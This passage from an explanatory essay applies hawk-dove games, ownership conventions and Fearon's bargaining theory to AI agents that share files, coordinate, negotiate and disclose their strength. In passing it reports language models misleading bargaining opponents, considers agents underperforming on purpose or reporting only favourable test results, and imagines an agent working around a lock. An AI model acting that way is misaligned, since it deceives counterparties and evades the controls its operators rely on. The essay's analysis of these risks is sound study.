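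Wilson (2018), in *The Meaning of Property in Things*, extends the argument by treating property as a custom found in all human societies and in no other species. Animals can hold and defend things, but only humans can claim "This is mine!" and expect others to accept the claim as a reason. If that is correct, we can learn about fighting from a speckled wood butterfly defending its sunspot, but very little about property. Hodgson also distinguished property from possession, but he thought the difference was legal rights, whereas Wilson thinks it is morality.

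The effect of merit supports Wilson, because a pure convention needs only a visible difference, and whether it came from work or luck should not matter. People's restraint in taking games also supports him, but the results from California do not. Those participants settled into complementary roles without talking or knowing that the roles existed, and one side got five times as much as the other. A shared sense of right seems unlikely to explain that outcome.

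The whaling chats fit both accounts because the players gave mixed reasons. They spoke of stealing and of playing nicely, but the argument they repeated most was that double strikes lost money. One defended restraint by saying that "its really not worth it otherwise". Wilson would answer that people find arguments about costs persuasive only when they already share an understanding. He may be right, but his account is difficult to test because it fits either result. If a group establishes order, Wilson could say that its members shared a sense of what was right, and if it does not, he could say that they failed to perceive the same acts in the same way. To test the account, researchers would need to measure that shared sense before play begins.

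A third possibility, between these two, is that players favour the person who earned the prize because they expect everyone else to find that solution obvious, whether or not they think it just. Culture would then determine which solution seems obvious, and players would follow it out of self-interest. To distinguish this from Wilson's view, researchers could let a group develop a firm habit of yielding to the player who had not worked for the tokens, then bring in newcomers who had watched the group do this. Newcomers who only wanted to coordinate would follow the group, while those with a sense of what work deserves should resist, even if it left them worse off.

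## Could AI agents use ownership and priority rules?

The participants in those experiments already had an idea of possession. A software agent, a program that chooses its own steps towards a goal, respects possession only if its designers build in a rule or it learns one. Many agents now run on large language models, and companies sometimes have twenty or more agents work on the same piece of software.

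Suppose two of these agents want to edit the same file. If both edit it, their changes conflict and one agent loses its work. This is a hawk-dove game in which editing the file is hawk and leaving it to the other agent is dove. A record of who claimed the file first gives the agents different roles. If the agent that claimed it first edits the file and the other finds something else to do, they are following an ownership convention.

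### Locks and leases

In February 2026 Anthropic described a project in which several copies of its language model Claude worked on the same program. Each agent claimed a task by writing a text file to a shared folder, which programmers call taking a lock. According to *How Claude Built a C Compiler (with Agent Teams)*, no manager agent handed out the work. If two agents claimed the same task, the software that combined their files reported a conflict, and the second agent had to pick another task.

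An agent must check that a task is free and claim it in a single step. Otherwise two agents can both find the task free and claim it. Slides from a course at UT Austin adapt Anthropic's design by having each agent create a folder for its task. If two agents try to create the same folder, the computer lets only one succeed.

An animal intruder leaves because the owner would fight, but an agent that holds a lock doesn't have to fight. Some locks make escalation impossible because the system refuses the second agent. Others are only notices that agents are supposed to respect. A notice may not be enough, because losing a conflict can do an agent little harm. If finishing first is worth more than the work of redoing an edit, C is below V, and an agent that cared only about its own task would ignore the notice.

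Locks can also waste time. In January 2026 Cursor, which makes a code editor, reported that its agents held locks for too long or forgot to release them. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three and spent most of their time waiting. A contestant in the hawk-dove game loses nothing by giving way, but these agents lost time when they did.

A lease is a lock that expires, so an agent that crashes cannot block a file forever. Choosing the length of the lease is difficult. If edits take ten minutes on average and their lengths follow an exponential distribution, 37% of holders will still be working when a ten-minute lease runs out. A one-hour lease reduces this to 0.2%, but a crashed agent can then block the file for up to an hour. Holders can renew their leases while they work, unless they freeze or lose their connection.

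If that agent recovers and keeps acting on its expired lease, two agents will treat the file as their own, like Gilbert's swallowtails that occupied the same hilltop on alternate days. Such role errors can cancel the benefit of a convention. Engineers number the leases to prevent one agent from overwriting the other's work. If the first agent holds lease 7 and the next holds lease 8, the system rejects any change made under lease 7 once it has received a request under lease 8. The first agent loses its work, but the second agent's work is safe from it.

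### Why identical agents collide

A lock works because one agent's request arrives first. Without a difference like this, identical agents may be unable to take different roles. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) gives the example of two robots midway between two charging bays. If they run the same program and see the same scene, they always choose the same bay.

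Choosing at random helps two robots avoid picking the same bay. If each tosses a coin to choose between two bays, they choose different ones half the time. If they toss again after every failure, the chance that they are still stuck after ten attempts is about one in a thousand. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) analyses games in which both players score a point if they choose differently. Random choice works better in these games when there are more options, and with ten options, two players that choose at random succeed 90% of the time.

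Language models usually include some randomness in their answers, but copies of the same model share the same preferences. If two copies each pick the left bay 90% of the time, they choose different bays in only 18% of attempts.

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well copies of the same model coordinate, for 13 models. Each copy was told only that the other player was running the same model. They played once and could not communicate. A score of 1 is the best joint outcome, 0 is what the players would earn in a standard game-theoretic equilibrium, and −1 is the worst joint outcome.

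Several smaller models that anyone can download scored above 0 when the task was to make the same choice as the other player, but below −0.5 when both players gained by choosing differently. Most of the smaller models scored near 0 in chicken, which has the same structure as the hawk-dove game. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in both chicken and the game of choosing differently.

GPT-5.6 Luna's success is puzzling because Sinishaw and colleagues write that the copies had no player number or other signal to tell them apart. Two identical players who have the same information and choose independently between two options can choose differently at most half the time. To do better, the copies must have found some difference to use. They may have used the payoff table, if it listed one player's choices as rows and the other's as columns.

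The chicken score is harder to interpret because it measures the players' combined payoff. In many versions of chicken, that payoff is highest when both players give way, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the copies took different roles.

Designers can avoid the problem by giving each agent a number and letting the agent with the lower number go first. If the numbers are fixed, the same agent always wins. Drawing new numbers for each dispute gives each agent a chance to win, as the coin toss did in the hawk-dove game earlier.

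Agents also need a reason to obey the signal. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (2026) works out when it is rational to follow an outside signal in the game of chicken. The paper finds that signals support less cooperation when the temptation to take the prize is stronger.

### Robots that settle disputes by mock aggression

Mobile robots had the same problem long before language models did. In 2000, Richard Vaughan and colleagues proposed that robots blocking each other in a doorway should settle the dispute with a harmless display, as animals do. Zuluaga repeated the experiment in simulation in *Rage Amongst the Machines* (2005), with six robots carrying loads between two rooms, through doors and a stretch of corridor wide enough for only one.

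When two robots met, each chose a level of aggression and began to back away. The more aggressive robot tolerated a shorter distance between them, so it drove forward again first and pushed the other back until there was room to pass. The robots didn't need radio or identity numbers, because each could see what the other was doing.

Zuluaga ran 24 half-hour trials of each method and excluded a few outliers. A robot working alone made 21 deliveries on average, so six robots that never got in each other's way would have made 126.

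| How robots settled a blocked path | Average deliveries | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| No contest | 28.0 | 22% |
| Random aggression | 87.3 | 69% |
| Aggression increasing with time spent on the current trip | 79.5 | 63% |

The contest tripled the number of deliveries, though Zuluaga did not measure how much time it saved in each dispute. The comparison also favours the contest, because a robot without it went into a "panic" routine of waiting, turning and driving at random. A better routine for blocked robots would have narrowed the gap.

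Random aggression works like a coin toss that the robots act out by moving. Zuluaga had expected better results from favouring the robot that had invested more in its trip. But the narrow stretch was about halfway between the rooms, so robots that met there often had similar levels of aggression, and their contests took longer.

A later version based aggression on how long a robot had been in the narrow stretch, and this worked better. If a robot 8 metres into a corridor meets one that has gone 2 metres, the second should back out, because it would have less ground to cover again. Unlike a coin toss, this rule accounts for how much each robot would lose by backing out.

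In *Cost, Precision, and Task Structure in Aggression-based Arbitration for Minimalist Robot Cooperation*, Mitra and Shell compared this method with a fixed ranking, using two real robots that had to share a narrow passage. The contest performed worse as the passage got longer, because robots that met near the middle had almost equal claims and took a long time to settle them. A fixed ranking could then work better, even though it sometimes sent back the robot that had gone further.

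The ranking had a serious drawback in some of their simulations. The lower-ranked robot met the other every time it tried to cross, always retreated, and never completed a lap, while the dominant robot completed more than 15.

Mitra and Shell also let a robot retreat early if it was losing ground. A decision based on a single exchange matched the result of the full contest about 90% of the time. The robots could rely on what they observed because they ran programs written for a shared task, and none gained by exaggerating.

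### Rules that agents learn

Designers imposed the locks and most of the robots' rules, but agents can also learn to connect a role with an action. De Beule (2012), in *Overcoming the Tragedy of the Commune in the Hawk-Dove game*, simulated agents that received an arbitrary signal, "first" or "second", before each hawk-dove contest. The agents started with no rule for what the signals meant.

Each agent keeps a score for every combination of signal and action, and chooses each action with a probability proportional to its score for the current signal. After a contest, the scores for that signal shrink slightly, and the agent adds its payoff to the score of the action it used. Suppose hawk and dove both start at 10 for the signal "first", scores shrink by 5%, and an agent gets a payoff of 2.5 from playing hawk. Its scores become 12 and 9.5, so it will choose hawk 56% of the time when it next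 sees that signal. If the scores had started at 1, the same payoff would raise the chance of hawk to 78%. An agent with low starting scores therefore learns quickly, but may settle on a poor choice after a few lucky results.

In De Beule's simulations, a fixed group of agents did not always reach a shared convention, because some became set in different habits. When new agents regularly replaced old ones, the newcomers kept exploring and adopted whichever rule was becoming common. The population could then settle on either "first wins" or "second wins".

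De Beule also let learners compete with permanent hawks and doves in a population of 100, where success determined which agents were replaced. The learners had an advantage over a wide range of settings if they had enough time to learn between replacements, but lost it when they learned too hastily.

Letting agents choose their partners can change what they learn. In simulations by Foley and colleagues, agents with that choice usually learned a rule that visitors win. In another version, agents did not distinguish between hosting and visiting, and both agents in each meeting strengthened or weakened their connection. One agent often learned to give way to everyone, and the others learned to be aggressive and visit only that agent. This avoids fights without an ownership rule, so designers who want agents to respect claims cannot assume they will learn to.

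### What language models have learned to do

Populations of language models can develop conventions, at least when agreement benefits every agent. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) paired 24 agents at random and asked each to choose a letter from a list of ten. Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent had a record of only its last five meetings and no information that it belonged to a larger group. With three of the four models, nearly all the agents were using the same letter by the fifteenth round.

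Some letters won more often than others, even when individual agents had no initial preference for them, so testing one agent alone would not have revealed which convention the group would adopt. Some conventions were also harder to overturn than others. When Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used a different letter, these agents had to make up between 2% and 67% of the population to convert the rest, depending on the model and the letter.

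This experiment is only indirect evidence about ownership, because the agents had nothing to fight over. In one test, after failing to match, an agent switched letters 97% of the time. The same habit would work poorly in a hawk-dove contest between two copies of the same agent. If both escalated and then both switched, both would hold back, and they would still be in the same role.

*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on Battle of the Sexes, a game in which both players want to choose the same option but each prefers a different one. People who play it repeatedly often take turns. When GPT-4 played ten rounds against a program that alternated between the two options, it kept choosing its favourite.

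GPT-4 predicted the program's moves correctly from the fifth round, so it could recognise the pattern, but it did not use the pattern to choose its own moves. When Akata and colleagues asked it to predict the other player's move before making its own, it began to alternate from the sixth round.

GPT-4 is now an old model, and *FAIRGAME* (2025) tested newer ones on the same game. Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly by the final rounds, while Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. Models therefore differ in their ability to settle on a shared choice, and results for one model may not predict much about how its successors behave.

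A direct test of the ownership convention would have two agents play a hawk-dove game and vary which one holds the prize. It would also need to reverse the payoffs or labels, to see whether a model respects possession itself or just prefers a familiar word such as "owner". Neither Akata and colleagues nor Sinishaw and colleagues varied possession, and experiments that vary it seem to be rare, if any exist. Whether language models would respect each other's claims without a lock to enforce them therefore remains largely unknown.

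### Outsiders, copies and permanent losers

The hawk-dove game suggests where such rules might fail, although these predictions are analogies, not measurements of AI agents. For example, agents from different groups may follow opposite conventions. If holders win in one group and newcomers win in the other, half of the meetings between groups end in a fight, and in the other half both sides give way. With V = 4 and C = 10, each agent averages −0.5 in these meetings, compared with 2 within its own group. Once about a third of an agent's meetings are with the other group, it would be better off in a population with no convention.

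Such a clash is plausible because different models can find different choices obvious. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), models had to choose the same option as an unseen partner without communicating. DeepSeek V3.2 chose option 6 because it was the midpoint of a row of equally good options, from 2 to 10. Claude Opus 4.5 identified different focal points in the payoff table. With a published standard for claims, agents would not have to guess.

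Operators can also copy their agents to claim more. If every agent is equally likely to arrive first, an operator running nine agents will make the first claim 90% of the time against a rival with one. As in Yee's model, the rival would still do worse by fighting. A rule can therefore prevent conflict while giving almost everything to whoever runs the most copies. Limiting claims per operator would address this, but only if the system can identify each agent's operator.

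A rival that can do nothing useful without the resource may have no reason to keep giving way. This is Grafen's desperado effect. The robot that never crossed the passage kept retreating because its program gave it no other choice, but an agent that chooses its own methods might look for a way around the lock. Leases reduce the problem by giving waiting agents a chance later, if the holder cannot renew its claim indefinitely.

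## Could AI agents avoid conflict by revealing what they can do?

A priority rule can settle a dispute without either side learning who would win a fight. If no rule covers the dispute, or one side rejects the rule, the two sides could compare their strength and the weaker one could settle for less. States could also do this, but they sometimes go to war instead.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why rational leaders go to war even though war destroys value. Whatever division of territory a war produces, both sides would have done better to agree on it beforehand. Fearon gives two main reasons they might still fail to agree. Each side may have private information about its strength or willingness to fight, and a reason to misstate it. Or the sides may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal.

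The argument also applies beyond states. Fearon notes that economists explain costly lawsuits in much the same way, and an AI agent that negotiates for a company could face the same problem.

### Two sides that both expect to win

In Fearon's example, two sides can divide $100 by agreement or fight for all of it. Fighting costs each side $20, win or lose, whereas in the hawk-dove game only the loser is harmed. A side that expects to win half the time values fighting at 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30, so it should accept any share above $30. The table extends the example to other estimates of the chance of winning.

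| A's estimate of its own chance | B's estimate of its own chance | Least A will accept | Least B will accept | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | $30 | $30 | $40 |
| 75% | 75% | $55 | $55 | −$10 |
| 100% | 100% | $80 | $80 | −$60 |
| 60% | 40% | $40 | $20 | $40 |

With these costs, no acceptable split exists once the two estimates add up to more than 140%. Suppose each side puts its chance of winning at 75% because it knows its own strengths but not its opponent's. If they pool what they know and agree that A would win 60% of the time, they move to the last row and can make a deal. They can do so even if the 60% is wrong, because the two estimates now add up to 100%.

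Talking is not enough to produce this agreement, because a weak side would gain by claiming to be strong. Fearon gives the example of the 1904 war between Japan and Russia. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about the forces on both sides. But Russia would not have believed Japan's claims about the quality of the Japanese army, and Japan could have ruined its plan of attack by revealing it.

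Even perfect information does not help if neither side can commit to a deal. Suppose whichever side attacks first wins 75% of the time, and both know it. Each can then expect $55 from a surprise attack, so each must receive at least $55 to stay peaceful, but there is only $100 to divide. Both would prefer an even split to war, but each could accept one only if something stopped the other from attacking first.

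### Making a claim checkable

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn that greater capability may not solve bargaining failures between AI systems by default, because these failures come from incentives rather than from a lack of skill. But software differs from an army in that its owner can copy it, run it many times and, in principle, let others read its code.

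Two agents could therefore hold, say, a hundred simulated contests between copies of themselves before the real dispute, whereas animals in the sequential assessment game can sample an opponent's strength only by fighting. If one agent's copies win 60 of the contests, both agents have seen the same evidence about their relative strength.

A trial may not predict the outcome of a real dispute. If both sides know this and interpret the result in the same way, they can still agree on a split. But they may fail to agree if one of them knows about an advantage that the trial missed. Suppose the trial indicates even chances, but A has a secret method that raises its real chance to 95%. A now wants at least $75 and B at least $30, so they fight. If the secret method had raised A's chance only to 85%, they could still have agreed.

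The cost of fighting therefore determines how accurate a test must be. When fighting costs each side $20, the two sides can still reach a deal despite a hidden advantage of up to 40 percentage points. When it costs each side $2, a hidden advantage of more than 4 points can prevent a deal. So disputes in which fighting costs software agents little may be the hardest to settle by testing, although they also waste the least.

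An agent can also manipulate its results by performing badly on purpose to keep an advantage secret, as Japan kept its plans secret, or by repeating a test and reporting only the best attempt. An agent that passes a test 30% of the time has an 83% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, analyse a party that announces one test but can secretly run more and choose which results to show. If the audience is uncertain enough about how many extra tests the party can run, and the party could gain by choosing among results, it does worse than if it could commit to the announced test alone. It therefore has a reason to let someone else run the test and publish every result. This would prevent selective reporting, but not deliberate underperformance.

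Reading an opponent's code might reveal what a test misses. Game theorists have studied this since Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium in 2004. In his model, each player submits a program that can read the other's program before it acts. A program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself can sustain cooperation, because if one player changes the code, the other's program will refuse to cooperate.

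Inspection has proved difficult in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received their opponents' code, but the top finishers ignored it. A later tournament let programs simulate their opponents instead. Language models have since made some progress. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) reports that models wrote programs that analysed an opponent's code and adapted to it. A language model's own strategy is harder to inspect than those programs, because it is encoded in numerical parameters rather than stated explicitly.

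The code shown must also be the code that the agent will run. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that an agent's owner may show only part of a program or change it after the inspection. Hammond and colleagues point to cryptographic methods that could prove which model produced an output, but they say that mutual transparency of this kind has no practical applications yet.

With a trusted third party, the two sides could avoid inspecting each other. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) describes a mediator that receives exact information from both sides and uses it to work out an agreement without passing on the details. This protects each side from its opponent but not from the mediator, which may have interests of its own.

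### Disclosure with conditions attached

An agent that can prove its strength may still prefer not to, because the proof could expose a weakness. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates this with two countries on the verge of war. Country 1 offers country 2 a share of some territory, and they fight if country 2 refuses. Country 1 does not know whether country 2 is strong or weak.

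Suppose the territory is worth 100 and each country would lose 20 by fighting, whoever wins. Country 2 would win 80% of the time if it is strong and 30% if it is weak, so the least it will accept is 60 if strong and 10 if weak. Country 1 believes there is a 20% chance that country 2 is strong. An offer of 60 would always prevent war and leave country 1 with 40. An offer of 10 would leave country 1 with 90 if country 2 is weak and an average of 0 if country 2 is strong and fights, which gives an overall average of 72. Country 1 therefore offers 10, and one dispute in five ends in war.

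Country 2 could let in inspectors to prove its strength, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences, which country 1 could then attack whether or not there was a war. If such an attack takes another 20 from country 2, a strong country 2 would end up with 40 after an inspection. It expects 60 from war without an inspection, so it keeps the inspectors out.

Without the weak point, parties might disclose their strength voluntarily. In the standard argument, the strongest parties prove their strength, so those that stay silent look weaker. The strongest of the silent parties then have a reason to prove theirs too, and this continues until only the weakest are silent. The weak point stops this process because silence no longer implies weakness.

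DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution lets each side make its disclosure depend on what the other has committed to do. Country 2 reveals everything only if country 1 has already committed to leave the weak point alone and to divide the territory in an agreed way. For example, the agreed division might give country 2 a share of 70 if it proves strong and 10 if it proves weak.

| Average payoff | Without disclosure | With conditional disclosure |
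|---|---|---|
| Country 1 | 72 | 78 |
| Country 2, if strong | 60 | 70 |
| Country 2, if weak | 10 | 10 |

Nobody loses, and there is no war. The deal works only because country 1 can check the information. If it had to take country 2's word, a weak country 2 would claim to be strong and collect 70.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that any achievable outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each party, whatever its private information, at least as much as that party could get while the others punished it. The proof assumes that parties can verify what others disclose and can make binding commitments that depend on everyone else's. It also assumes that the parties start with the same beliefs about how likely each kind of opponent is, and that they share a source of random numbers.

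In the basic version, each party cooperates only with the exact commitments it expects. DiGiovanni and Clifton also describe programs that simulate one another and cooperate with any program that discloses and cooperates in return. Two such programs could go on simulating each other forever, so each has a small chance, ε, of cooperating without further checks. An opponent can exploit this, but only slightly. If the highest possible payoff is u, cheating gains at most

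u × (1/(1 − ε)² − 1)

which is about 2 when u is 100 and ε is 1%.

Sharing a program could itself give away private information. To avoid this, DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that agents could place copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies would read each other's full code and report only what both sides' commitments allowed. The box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything else. Hammond and colleagues note that an AI system could also commit to erasing what it has learned, whereas people cannot forget at will.

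All of this is still theoretical. DiGiovanni and Clifton write that neither human institutions nor the AI systems of the time had the transparency and ability to make commitments that their model requires, and they leave open how to build the programs with machine learning.

The theorem also does not show that agents would choose the peaceful outcome. In the example, it allows an equilibrium in which the two countries always fight. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) explains why readable code does not remove bad outcomes. A program can ignore its opponent's code and always take the same action, so any pair of actions that was an equilibrium when the code was hidden remains one.

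### What language models do with private information

Experiments have begun to test how language models bargain when one knows more than the other. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models play both buyer and seller of cheap goods such as rice and soap. Each agent had a secret limit, the highest price it would pay or the lowest it would accept. In some trials, one agent also knew the other's limit. The agents had six rounds to exchange messages and offers.

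The better-informed agents were rarely honest about their limits. Another language model gave them average scores of 1.0 to 1.3 on a scale where 0 means outright lies, 1 means misleading but technically true, and 4 means fully helpful. In one trial, a seller that would have accepted $1.29 described $1.95 as a fair price.

Misleading the other side did not help. The agent that knew less received between 58% and 70% of the gains, the opposite of what game theory predicts. It usually opened with an ambitious offer, often beyond what its opponent could accept, while the informed agent opened more modestly and conceded more. The models reached a deal in at least 97% of trials, but this is weak evidence that they can avoid conflict, because the researchers made sure a profitable price always existed.

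When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its profit, it became a stronger but less honest bargainer. When they trained buyer and seller together, bargaining became more aggressive, the gains were split unevenly in the seller's favour, and the total gains fell. Companies that train agents for profit could therefore make the agents' unverified claims even less reliable.

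Erdogan and colleagues tested the effect of giving agents information that was certain to be true. They put it in the agents' instructions, which resembles disclosure with perfect verification. Ten models took part in trades, in bargaining over a price, and in auctions with three buyers and three sellers. With "coarse" information, agents in the trades and auctions learned only how others ranked, for example which seller had the lowest costs. With "full" information, they learned the exact values. The table shows the share of the available gains that some of the models achieved.

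| Setting and model | Coarse information | Full information |
|---|---|---|
| Trade, GPT-6 Sol | 98% | 91% |
| Trade, GPT-6 Luna | 69% | 79% |
| Trade, Claude Sonnet 5 | 72% | 86% |
| Auction, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Auction, Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 64% |
| Auction, Grok 4.7 | 97% | 62% |

Exact information helped some models find better trades. It also led several to make more counteroffers that increased their own gain but reduced the total gain. In the auctions, agents that knew everyone's values demanded better prices, and many profitable sales didn't happen. For example, a buyer might be willing to pay $80 for something that costs the seller $40. If the buyer bids $50 and the seller asks $70, they don't trade, even though each knows the other's limit.

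Fearon's private information cannot explain this failure, because the agents had no private information. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, treats incompatible demands as a separate cause of conflict. Two agents can learn through disclosure that many acceptable splits exist, but they still need a way to choose the same one, such as a convention of splitting equally. In the auctions, each agent also had only one chance to name a price, so an agent that asked for too much could not back down.

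Neither experiment let agents attack each other, test each other's strength or make disclosure conditional, and the worst outcome was a missed sale. The results show that models mislead opponents about private information and that some bargain worse when they have more of it. Whether verifying each other's strength would prevent a damaging fight remains untested in these experiments.

### When the weaker side is better off unknown

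Revealing who is stronger can also lead to coercion. In Fearon's model, a side that knows its opponent's position exactly demands as much as the opponent will give up without fighting. If each side is equally likely to win and fighting would cost the opponent $20, that is $70 of the $100. If the stronger side would win 90% of the time, the weaker one expects to lose $10 by fighting, so it will give up everything.

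Disclosure can prevent wars or only help the strong, depending on what the parties believed beforehand. In the example with two countries, suppose country 1 thinks there is a 60% chance that country 2 is strong. A low offer is now too risky, so country 1 offers 60 whether country 2 is strong or weak, and there is no war. If inspectors could prove that country 2 was weak, country 1 would offer it only 10. Disclosure would not prevent any fighting, and a weak country 2 would get 50 less.

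A weak party could refuse to disclose what it can do unless its opponent first agreed to better terms. Or it might reveal only that an acceptable deal exists. In Erdogan and colleagues' price bargaining, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.7 did better with that information than with exact limits, but GPT-6 Sol did worse. A strong opponent may still reject generous terms, and it may treat a refusal to reveal more as a sign of weakness.

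The ability to make binding commitments also creates dangers, because it makes threats credible as well as promises. Hammond and colleagues give the example of ransomware, which becomes more effective if the attacker can guarantee to restore the victim's data after payment. Two agents may also commit to incompatible demands before either knows what the other has done. Clifton therefore doubts that every improvement in transparency and commitment would reduce conflict. Perfect transparency and commitment might remove the causes of conflict that Fearon identified, but partial improvements could lead agents to make more threats and carry out more of them.
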